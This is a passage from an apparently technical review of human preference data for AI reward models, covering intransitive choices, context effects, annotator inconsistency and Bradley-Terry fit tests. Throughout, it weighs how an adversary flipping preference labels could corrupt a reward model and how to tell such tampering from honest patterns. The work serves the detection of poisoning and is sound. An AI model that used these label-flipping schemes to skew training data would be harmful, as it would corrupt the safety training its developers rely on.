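This is because a person with a single fixed ranking makes each choice either always or never, so each rate is 1 or 0. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C, so the rate for A over B plus the rate for B over C minus the rate for A over C is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other ranking gives 1 or less, so no mixture of rankings can average more than 1. The adviser's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time would score 1.1. Changing rankings alone could not explain those rates, even though they contain no cycle. With up to five options, any set of rates that satisfies all the triangle inequalities could have come from a mixture of rankings.

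The first of Tversky's participants chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, so 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 comes to 1.15, above the limit of 1. But with only 20 answers per pair, sampling error could easily produce violations this large (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation in only one of the eight participants. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices and found four significant violations, which is within the 5% false positive rate their test allows. They then reran Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. One student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets.

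A dataset that passes this test may still contain people with cyclic preferences. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared transitive and intransitive models directly on Tversky's data and four replications with the same gambles. They rejected weak stochastic transitivity for three of Tversky's eight participants. Three of the replications tested all their participants, 77 people in total, so they give a better idea of how common cycles are. Depending on the statistical method, a model with cyclic choice rates best described 24 to 31 of these 77 people, and for 11 to 20 people the best model also broke the triangle inequalities.

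Ranyard and colleagues also used answers to a separate set of questions to identify 29 people whose choices were likely to cycle. Of these, 19 or 20 did cycle, compared with 4 or 5 of 31 people not identified this way. Most of those who cycled seemed to weigh every difference instead of ignoring the small ones. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found few people whose choices fitted any version of the threshold rule.

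### Asking every question twice

Repeating questions helps separate real cycles from mistakes. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between lotteries for real money, and asked each question twice. They used 11 sets of three lotteries. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each outcome equally likely. X has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Y, Y has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a five-ninths chance of paying more than X. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

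On this set, the students' three answers formed a cycle about 60% of the time. The average across the ten experimental sets was 26.5%, and the rate on a control set was 6%. In most of the cycles, however, students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is the reverse of the cycle that inspired the design.

Some of these cycles must come from slips. If a person has a fixed ranking and gives the wrong answer with probability e on every question, the three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). The same person answers a repeated question differently with probability 2e(1 − e). So if slips were the only cause, cycles would be half as common as reversals. Butler and Pogrebna's students reversed 32% of their answers, so slips would produce cycles 16% of the time, well short of the observed 26.5%.

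The same calculation gives a baseline for preference labels. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reversed 32% of their comparisons of AI answers when asked again. If slips were equally common on every pair, about 16% of their triples would look cyclic in a single round of questions, even if all ten people had transitive preferences.

Slips cannot explain the set with 60% cycles. A person with a fixed ranking would cycle at most half the time, even if every slip fell on the same pair. A person who drew a new transitive ranking for each question would cycle at most a third of the time.

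Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimates how many of the students truly had cyclic preferences. The true-and-error model assumes that each person has one true pattern of answers to the three questions and keeps it across both rounds. Two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. Each question has its own rate of slips, which are answers that differ from the person's true pattern. The model can distinguish true cycles from slips because people seldom make the same slips in both rounds. If the slip rate is 20% on each question, a person whose true ranking is one slip away from a given cycle shows that cycle 13% of the time in one round, but only 1.6% of the time in both. A person who truly holds the cyclic preference shows it 51% of the time in one round and 26% in both.

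Birnbaum estimates that 51% of the students truly held the more common cycle on the most successful set. The estimates were 34% and 38% on two other sets and averaged 18% across all 11. The 51% is less certain than the rest because the model fits that set poorly, with 33 students showing the cycle only in the first round and 13 only in the second. The students had ranked the three lotteries between the rounds, which may have changed some of their preferences.

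Two further results from Butler and Pogrebna suggest that carelessness was not the main cause. The 51 students who reversed the fewest answers averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6. The cycles also depended on the exact prizes. When the researchers changed the set that had produced the most cycles, swapping the lowest prizes of X and Z and raising Z's top prize from £27 to £30, cycles fell from 119 in 200 to 42 in 200.

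Other studies with the true-and-error model found fewer cycles, so the Warwick rates are at the high end. One of these studies, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), tested for the cycles that Tversky had predicted.

Birnbaum also shows how the triangle inequalities can miss cycles. Suppose a third of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, another third have the reverse cycle, and the rest rank the options A, B, C. Overall, people choose A over B, B over C, and A over C two thirds of the time each. Those rates meet even the strong standard, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. The test by Regenwetter and colleagues also requires one person's repeated choices to be independent. Birnbaum reported evidence that they are not, and Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that his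 tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates.

An investigator who suspects a particular annotator can use the version of the model in *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020), which estimates how much of the time one person truly holds each pattern of preferences.

### Cycles from pooling consistent people

Pooling labels from consistent annotators can also create a cycle that none of them holds. With the adviser's three rankings, for example, the votes are:

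| | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (ranks A, B, C) | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 (ranks B, C, A) | B | B | C |
| Annotator 3 (ranks C, A, B) | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

If everyone has a transitive ranking, the triangle inequality implies that the three majorities in a cycle cannot average more than two thirds. If a large dataset contains a cycle with majorities of 75%, pooling different people's choices cannot be the whole explanation.

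Weaker misfits are easier to produce. The misfitting dataset scores 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.62 = 0.84, which is within the limit. Suppose 62% of annotators rank the answers A > B > C, 16% rank them C > B > A, 11% rank them B > C > A, and 11% rank them C > A > B. If every annotator always follows their own ranking, exactly 73% choose A over B, 73% choose B over C, and 62% choose A over C. Consistent annotators could therefore produce this dataset without an adversary.

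Difficulty comparing options could also explain intransitive choices. If two options differ in so many ways that people struggle to compare them, choices between them will be closer to 50–50 than the difference in value warrants. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) tests which explanation fits real data. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, but the same rates would arise if 39% of people always put fruit snacks first, 61% always put KitKat first, and most people in both groups preferred KitKat to M&M's.

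Some choice rates fit only one of these explanations. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. A hard comparison between A and C can explain this, but differences between people cannot, because the rates violate the triangle inequality. The two-to-one cycle can come from differences between people but not from a hard comparison, which only pulls choices towards 50–50 and so cannot make people choose C over A more than half the time.

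Si applied a statistical test based on this reasoning to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people were enough to explain the failures of strong stochastic transitivity. These differences explained more of the real data than hard comparisons did, even though they are a more restrictive explanation and fit fewer randomly generated datasets. An investigator with pooled labels should therefore consider differences between annotators before concluding that individuals choose intransitively.

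### How often honest cycles occur, and where

The best estimates for individuals come from gambles that researchers designed to cause cycles. Roughly 20% to 40% of people seem to have cyclic preferences over these gambles, and about half do on the most effective set. The rate is probably much lower for options that weren't chosen to cause cycles. In Butler and Pogrebna's control set, the cycle rate was 6%, and only one student gave the same cycle in both rounds.

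These rates may not carry over to preference labels, because comparing two long answers is a different task from choosing between small bets. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) state that human preferences often form cycles and build a reward model to represent them, but Tversky's experiments are among the evidence they cite. If a dataset includes both human labels and verdicts from AI judges (language models that compare outputs in place of people), an investigator should count cycles separately for each, because research on human choice does not show how often an AI judge will cycle.

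The experiments suggest that honest cycles are most likely when options trade one attribute against another in small steps. Suppose answer A contains two factual errors but reads beautifully, B contains one error and reads fairly well, and C has no errors but reads badly. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one error will choose A over B and B over C for their style, then C over A for its accuracy. The same annotator should produce cycles in the same direction on other sets of answers with the same trade-off, and repeat them when asked again. The cycles should disappear when the answers differ by two errors at each step.

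The number of cycles is a poor guide to how many labels are wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues consider 102 options in perfect order. Reversing the preference between the best and the worst creates 100 cycles, while reversing it between two options two places apart creates only one. An adversary who reversed the majority on one well-chosen pair could therefore make a whole dataset look intransitive. All 100 cycles would contain that pair, whereas annotators who overlook small differences would produce cycles involving many different pairs.

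## Choices that change with context, wording and occasion

An annotator with cyclic preferences may answer each question the same way every time. Other honest annotators change their answer to the same question depending on what else they can see, how the developer words it, or the day they are asked. A context effect is a change in someone's preference between two options caused by the other options shown or by how the choice is presented. Several context effects push many people's choices in the same direction, as an adversary would.

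### Three effects of a third option

Suppose shoppers split evenly between two beers. A six-pack of A costs $1.80 and scores 50 out of 100 for quality, while a six-pack of B costs $2.60 and scores 70. Under the Boltzmann rule, any third beer takes buyers from A and B in equal proportion, so A and B stay level. Researchers have documented three ways in which people depart from this rule. The shares in the table are invented to illustrate them:

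| Effect | Third beer (C) | A | B | C | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third beer | | 50% | 50% | | 1 to 1 |
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | 59% | 39% | 2% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Compromise | $3.40, quality 90 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 1 to 1.5 |
| Similarity | $2.65, quality 71 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 to 1 |

In the attraction effect, C is a decoy that costs as much as A but is worse. C is still cheaper than B, so it makes only A look good by comparison. In the compromise effect, C is better and more expensive than both other beers, which makes B the middle option. In the similarity effect, C is almost a copy of B, so the two split B's buyers.

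All three effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives because they change the odds of choosing A over B. The attraction effect also violates regularity, the weaker condition that adding an option never raises an existing option's share. The compromise effect violates regularity only if the middle option's own share rises, which doesn't happen in the table.

Differences between people can explain some of these departures. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out that the pooled choices of groups with fixed preferences can violate independence. The similarity row would arise if half the shoppers always bought A and the other half wanted quality but couldn't tell B from C. No such mixture can violate regularity. A shopper with a fixed ranking who picks A from all three beers would also pick A if only A and B were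 offered, so removing C can't reduce the number of shoppers who buy A.

### How far the attraction effect extends

In 1977 Duncan Luce described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto contradicted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, each described by two attributes. (Beers A and B and the decoy above come from their materials.) Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups of students, by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The students chose the decoy about 2% of the time.

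The effect was smaller when the same students chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of them chose again without the decoys, and the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% with the decoys. Excluding the few choices of a decoy, 109 of 541 choices changed. In 69 of these, the student chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40, only when it was absent. If random changes are equally common in both directions, about 80 of the 109 had nothing to do with the decoy. Huber and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because students repeated their earlier answers.

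Castillo lists later reports of the attraction effect in choices of job candidates, medication and investments, and among bees, frogs and moulds. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect depends heavily on how people learn about the options. Of their 38 studies, five described every attribute with numbers alone, and four of those produced a significant attraction effect. In 27 others, people could judge at least one attribute without a number, for instance by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph of a hotel room, and none produced the effect. Five more combined numbers with pictures or descriptions, and two of those produced it.

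Two of the studies compared numbers and pictures directly. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and some also saw a decoy slightly worse than the risky gamble. The chance of winning appeared either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. These are the shares who chose the risky gamble:

| | Two gambles | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First study, percentage | 14% | 28% |
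| First study, wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second study, percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Second study, wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy affected choices only when people could compare the probabilities as numbers. Some decoys seemed to make people less likely to choose the option they resembled. When Frederick and colleagues added a diluted grape drink to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

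Yang and Lynn in 2014 and Trendl and colleagues in 2021 also raised doubts about how widely the attraction effect applies. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that the effect shouldn't be expected when people care much more about something else or are unlikely to notice that one option is worse than another. Simonson argues that the effect is common in both well-designed studies and real life when price is one of the attributes.

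Reading two answers in full is more like tasting two drinks than comparing figures in a table. Frederick and colleagues also found no attraction effect when they described quality in words instead of numbers. The effect is therefore probably weak in preference labels, unless the interface shows numerical scores beside the answers.

### Detecting the effects in choice data

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, developed a test that does not require an investigator to guess the effect in advance. In their context-dependent utility model, every option can raise or lower the appeal of every other option in the set. If u_AB is the effect of B's presence on A's appeal, then

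P(A from A, B and C) = exp(u_AB + u_AC) / [exp(u_AB + u_AC) + exp(u_BA + u_BC) + exp(u_CA + u_CB)]

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the special case in which each option affects all its rivals equally. The test fits the model with and without this restriction and checks whether removing it improves the fit by more than chance would. With six options, the restricted model has 5 free parameters and the full model has 29.

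In simulations, the test wrongly rejected independence slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. A more flexible test, which let the appeal of an option differ freely from set to set, raised far too many false alarms on small and medium-sized datasets. Seshadri and colleagues' own test firmly rejected independence in surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to work and to the shops.

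Newer models can also identify which effect is present. In *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attraction effect appears as a positive influence of the decoy on its target, and a similarity effect as a negative influence of one option on another like it. A compromise effect appears as a positive joint influence of two extreme options on the one between them. Like Tomlinson and Benson's model, this one uses the options' features, such as price, so it can learn from options that appear only once. Analyzing comparisons of AI outputs would usually require such a model because a given output may appear in only one comparison.

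But these methods cannot detect third-option effects in labels that only compare pairs. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the influences in their model cannot be recovered if every choice set has the same size. When only A and B are offered, the log-odds of choosing A are u_AB − u_BA, and neither term appears in the log-odds for any other pair. The model can therefore fit any set of choice rates, including those in the misfitting dataset.

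Other options can still affect the labels in a file of pairs. Suppose a developer asks annotators to rank four outputs, A to D, shown together, then splits each ranking into six pairs. The file contains only pairs, but the annotators saw C and D when they compared A with B. If C was nearly a copy of B, or made B the middle option, it may have changed how they ranked A and B. An investigator who doesn't know how the developer collected the pairs could mistake this effect for tampering.

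### What can change a choice between two options

Even when people see only two options, the presentation can change their answers. In the second gamble study, without a decoy, 21% chose the risky gamble when its chance of winning was shown as a percentage, and 34% did when it was shown as a wheel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference changes the reward gap by 0.66. An adversary would have to flip at least 13% of the labels to produce the same change.

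An earlier question can have a similar effect. In another study by Frederick and colleagues, everyone saw the wheels. Without a decoy, 71% of people who estimated the chances before choosing took the safe gamble, compared with 60% of those who estimated them afterwards. In Shen and Liu's *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (2016), people made a choice designed to produce the attraction effect, then one designed to produce the compromise effect. Those who had chosen the target with a decoy present were later less drawn to the middle option than those who had chosen it from a pair. An annotator's label can therefore depend on the comparisons that came before it.

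The order of the two outputs can also affect choices. Suppose output A is better than B by a reward gap of 1, and annotators treat whichever output comes first as if its reward were 0.5 higher. They will choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% of the time when it comes second. If the developer randomises the order, the overall rate is 72%, close to the 73% that unbiased annotators would give. But if one model's outputs always come first, the fitted reward gap is 1.5 if that model produced A and 0.5 if it produced B. The developer then can't tell from the labels whether annotators prefer that model's outputs or whichever output comes first.

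Wording can change answers even when the facts stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. They also cite experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher numerical rating. If a developer collects some labels as direct choices and derives others from ratings, the two sets may disagree even if everyone answered honestly.

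Finally, forcing annotators to choose can create an apparent preference where they have none. Survey researchers have found that answers change a lot when they add a "don't know" option. Suppose 60% of annotators have a real preference between two answers and split evenly, while the other 40% have none. If 70% of those without a preference pick the longer answer, it wins 58% of the labels. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn that people like length. This is more harmful than the random choice that Saravanan and colleagues assume, because random choices average out over many pairs.

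### The same annotator on different occasions

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for contradictions between ratings by the same annotator. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The team used a language model that measures similarity of meaning to find closely matching items rated by the same person, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

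Both rates are uncertain. In a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, reported in an appendix to the paper, 54.9% are inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure counts many reasonable answers as inconsistent. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, asking which personal details a school keeps about its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. The paper's breakdown implies that annotators gave the more harmful prompt the higher rating in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

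The other three pairs are a better test because the two prompts made the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The results for each pair of prompts were:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
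| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences were about as common for the app prompts as for the reactor prompts, but only the reactor prompts had clearly different averages. On the app prompts, some annotators rated one wording much higher and some the other, so the differences cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, one wording drew higher ratings overall, and one annotator gave it 100 and the other wording 0. The higher-rated prompt asked for a rapid increase in reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and some annotators may have thought this more dangerous than the other prompt's request to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others could disagree.

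PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which a person rated the same response from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart (the average difference was 35) and sorted them by likely cause:

- 25 were "non-attitudes", in which the annotator probably had no preference to report. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
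- 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- 4 were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 and later 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- 1 was a genuine but unsettled view, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

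These figures don't show how often each cause occurs, because the sample is small and contains only people who had contradicted themselves. The sorting also depended on the researchers' opinion of what people could plausibly have preferences about. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. Inattention could also explain some of these cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

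In both datasets, people rated one item at a time instead of choosing between two. An annotator who is harsher one day may mark both outputs down by 30 points and still prefer the same one, so inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean inconsistent preference labels. The 32% reversal rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more direct evidence about preference labels, though it comes from only ten people.

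### Inconsistent annotators who lean the same way

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. They measured consistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. When they removed the less consistent half, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

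This result is weaker evidence of unreliability than it sounds. The prompts within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones may look inconsistent, while one who rates everything about self-harm near 100 looks consistent. High ratings also leave little room for variation, which could produce some of the link between consistency and severity. Some verdicts would change with any smaller group of annotators. In simulated votes by five people at a time, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, compared with 11 for the inconsistent half.

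The least consistent PluriHarms annotators nearly all leaned towards calling harmful prompts harmless, with no sign of coordination. An investigator could still easily mistake this pattern for a group's attempt to weaken an AI system's safety training. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person rather than dividing the annotators into a reliable group and an unreliable one. Age, education, politics, personality and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues measured hardly predicted it, so an investigator cannot use such traits to identify the people whose honest answers will be erratic.

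### Which honest patterns look planned

Contradictions like the three scores for "Hello" have no consistent direction, so at worst they resemble random label flips. Honest patterns are most likely to look planned when many annotators share them because they all saw the same presentation. If one model's outputs always come first, a preference for the first position looks like a deliberate effort to favor that model. If annotators without a preference pick the longer answer, someone may appear to be promoting long answers. If the developer rewords the instructions or redesigns the interface halfway through a project, the labels may shift on a particular date, as they would if someone had gained access to the file that day.

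To recognise these patterns, an investigator needs to know the position of each output, the wording and interface in use at the time, and the order in which each annotator saw the comparisons. A shift caused by the presentation should begin when the presentation changes and affect many of the annotators who saw the change. If only a few annotators shift while others with the same screens and instructions do not, the presentation alone probably does not explain the shift. Those few may have different values or be falsifying their labels.

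## Testing whether the assumed model fits the data

An investigator needs to know whether the assumed model fits the data before looking for the cause of a misfit. A fit test is a statistical test of whether a dataset could have come from a given choice model. It fits the model to the labels as closely as possible, then checks whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

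### How the test measures misfit

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a fit test for data in which people compare n items in pairs, k times per pair. The null hypothesis is that some set of rewards makes the Bradley-Terry formula true for every pair that people compared, and the alternative is that no set of rewards does. The investigator doesn't need to know the rewards, but the test can't reveal anything about pairs that nobody compared.

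To measure the distance from the model, Makur and Singh subtract the closest Bradley-Terry model's choice rate for each pair from the true rate. They square these gaps, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of items. With many items, the result is roughly the typical gap per pair. For the misfitting dataset (73%, 73% and 62%), an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which predict 62%, 62% and 73%, each off by 11 percentage points.

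Finding the closest model exactly is difficult, so the test uses a substitute that Makur and Singh prove is always within a constant factor of the true distance. Imagine a walker who stands on one item, picks a rival at random and moves to it if a person prefers the rival in a single comparison. The walker spends more time on better items. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the walker also crosses between any two items equally often in both directions. In the misfitting dataset, this balance fails:

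| Pair | Crossings per 1,000 steps | Crossings the other way |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 104 from B to A | 69 from A to B |
| B and C | 73 from C to B | 38 from B to C |
| A and C | 97 from A to C | 62 from C to A |

The walker drifts around the loop from C to B to A and back to C, crossing each pair 35 more times in that direction than in the other. The test statistic estimates the sum of the squared imbalances. Chance alone makes observed imbalances differ from zero, so the formula corrects for this using how well the labels on each pair agree. Agreement can't be measured on a pair with only one label, so the formula leaves such pairs out.

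### The smallest deviation it can detect

A test can reject a true model or accept a false one. Makur and Singh define the critical threshold as the smallest distance at which the best possible test can keep the sum of these two error probabilities to at most one half in the worst case. When people have compared every pair, this threshold is proportional to 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves this rate and that no other test can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

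A rough calculation shows where the rate comes from. With k labels on a pair, chance makes that pair's squared gap uncertain by about 1/k. Averaging over roughly n² pairs divides this uncertainty by n, which leaves 1/(nk). Taking the square root to get back to the gap itself gives a rate of 1/√(nk).

For 100 items and 10 comparisons per pair, 1/√1,000 is 0.032, a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. This omits the constants in the theorem, so the real figure could be several times larger. Pooling the pairs still helps a great deal, because the standard error for a single evenly split pair with ten labels is 16 points.

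Pooling also makes the test poor at detecting a few badly altered pairs. A set of 100 items has 4,950 pairs. If an adversary turned a 73% majority into a 27% minority on ten of them, the typical gap would be only about 2 points. Checking each pair separately wouldn't help much. A shift of 46 points on a pair with ten labels is about 3.3 standard errors, and roughly five of the untouched pairs would be at least that far from their predicted rates by chance.

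### Getting the threshold by shuffling

Because the theorem doesn't supply the constants, Makur and Singh set the test's cut-off by shuffling the data in a way that makes no difference under the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a loop of preferences is as likely as its reverse, for any rewards and loops of any length. For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, three single comparisons produce the loop "A over B, B over C, C over A" with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or 6.4%. The reverse loop, "B over A, C over B, A over C", has probability 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, also 6.4%. In the misfitting dataset, the probabilities are 20% and 4.5%.

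The procedure follows the walker through the recorded labels until the walker returns to its starting point, replaces the labels on that loop with those for the reverse loop, and repeats this many times. If the data record which item came first, the procedure also reassigns results at random between the two orders, which removes any advantage of coming first. The investigator recalculates the statistic after each round of shuffling and uses the 95th percentile of the results as the threshold. If the statistic for the original dataset is above the threshold, the test rejects the model.

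Makur and Singh also simulated many datasets from Bradley-Terry models with random rewards and used the 95th percentile of the test statistic as the threshold. The resulting thresholds were similar to those from shuffling. In their simulations, shuffling produced about the same threshold whether or not the original data obeyed the model, as it should.

### Honest data that fail

Makur and Singh applied the test to sports results, where each match is a comparison between two teams. For one-day international cricket from 1999 to 2017, they took the eight teams that had played each other most and tested results from the most recent few years, then from longer and longer periods. The test rejected the Bradley-Terry model for most of these periods, partly because home teams have a large advantage. For fifteen American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted well over short periods but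 not over long ones, probably because teams improve and decline.

Both results can occur without match-fixing, and both have close parallels in preference labels. An advantage for the output shown first is like home advantage, and an investigator can test for it by comparing the two display orders. A change of annotators or instructions during a project is like a change in the teams' strength, and an investigator can check for it by testing shorter periods separately.

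### Trying a different curve

A dataset might also fail because people's choices depend on a single score per item but not through the logistic curve. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extended their approach to models of the form

P(A over B) = F(score of A − score of B)

where F is a rising curve that the investigator chooses in advance. In these models, an item's appeal on each occasion is its score plus a random error, and people pick the item with the greater appeal. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed errors, which make F the cumulative normal curve. With the logistic curve, the model is Bradley-Terry.

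This version of the test estimates the scores from half the labels and measures the misfit on the other half. The smallest detectable deviation is again proportional to 1/√(nk) when people have compared every pair. In the paper's simulations with 15 to 55 items, the threshold for the statistic was about 0.75n/k, which gives some idea of the missing constant. If this also holds for 100 items and 10 comparisons per pair, the threshold corresponds to a typical gap of 2.7 points, and a deviation would have to be somewhat larger for the test to detect it reliably.

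Makur and Singh then tested votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare answers from two language models. They treated each language model as an item and repeatedly split the votes into halves at random. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups of language models, compared with about 60% for a group of 21. The logistic and normal curves both fitted the votes well for about nine language models, but neither fitted them for 21.

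The logistic and normal curves are so similar that switching between them rarely matters. If people choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the logistic curve predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. No rising curve can fit the misfitting dataset, because all these models imply strong stochastic transitivity, which that dataset violates.

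### Splitting log-odds into scores and cycles

Rejecting the model doesn't show where the misfit lies. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) offers a way to find it, the Hodge decomposition. This method splits the log-odds for each pair into the difference between the two items' scores and a cyclic remainder. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when the remainder is zero.

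In the misfitting dataset, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The log-odds for C over A are therefore −0.5, and the sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would be zero. The decomposition finds the scores that minimize the sum of squared errors. When people have compared every pair, an item's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other items, divided by the number of items. A's score is therefore (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, B's is (−1 + 1)/3 = 0 and C's is (−0.5 − 1)/3 = −0.5.

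| Pair | Log-odds | Part given by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The cycle sum of 1.5 leaves a residual of 0.5 on each pair. The squared log-odds add up to 2.25. The scores account for 1.5 of that total, and the cycle accounts for the remaining 0.75, or a third. The cycle sum is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two loop probabilities, 20% and 4.5%. A sum of 1.5 would be about two standard errors from zero with 26 labels on each pair, and about four with 100.

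The residuals are equal even if an adversary altered only the A–C labels, because the investigator can't tell from a single loop which of its pairs is the odd one out. Comparing more answers can make that pair identifiable. Suppose ten answers follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, except that the log-odds for one pair are off by 1.5. The residual is then 1.2 on that pair and 0.15 on each of the 16 pairs that share an answer with it. The investigator can see which pair is unusual but not why, since flipped labels could leave the same residuals as honest judgments that depart from the model on that pair.

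If some pairs are missing, part of the remainder can lie in loops of more than three answers. Suppose people compare six answers only in a ring, A with B, B with C and so on back to A, and choose each answer over the next one 60% of the time. No three answers are all compared with one another, so a search for three-way cycles would find nothing, but the log-odds around the ring add up to 2.4.

In the well-fitting dataset, an adversary made B look worse. The log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 2 for A over C, so the cycle sum is 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 0. The remainder is zero on every pair because the adversary's changes affected only the scores.

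### What a pass or a failure means

A failed test is not evidence of an attack, and a passed test is not evidence of honesty. All four combinations can occur:

| | Fits the Bradley-Terry model | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest labels** | Annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88% | Annotators choose A over C only 62% of the time because A is much longer and some of them dislike length |
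| **Corrupted labels** | An adversary flips A–B and B–C labels to lower B's reward, which gives 82%, 62% and 88% | An adversary flips 26% of the A–C labels and leaves the other pairs alone, which gives 73%, 73% and 62% |

The two datasets in the right-hand column are identical. Those on the left differ, but the test would reject each of them only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

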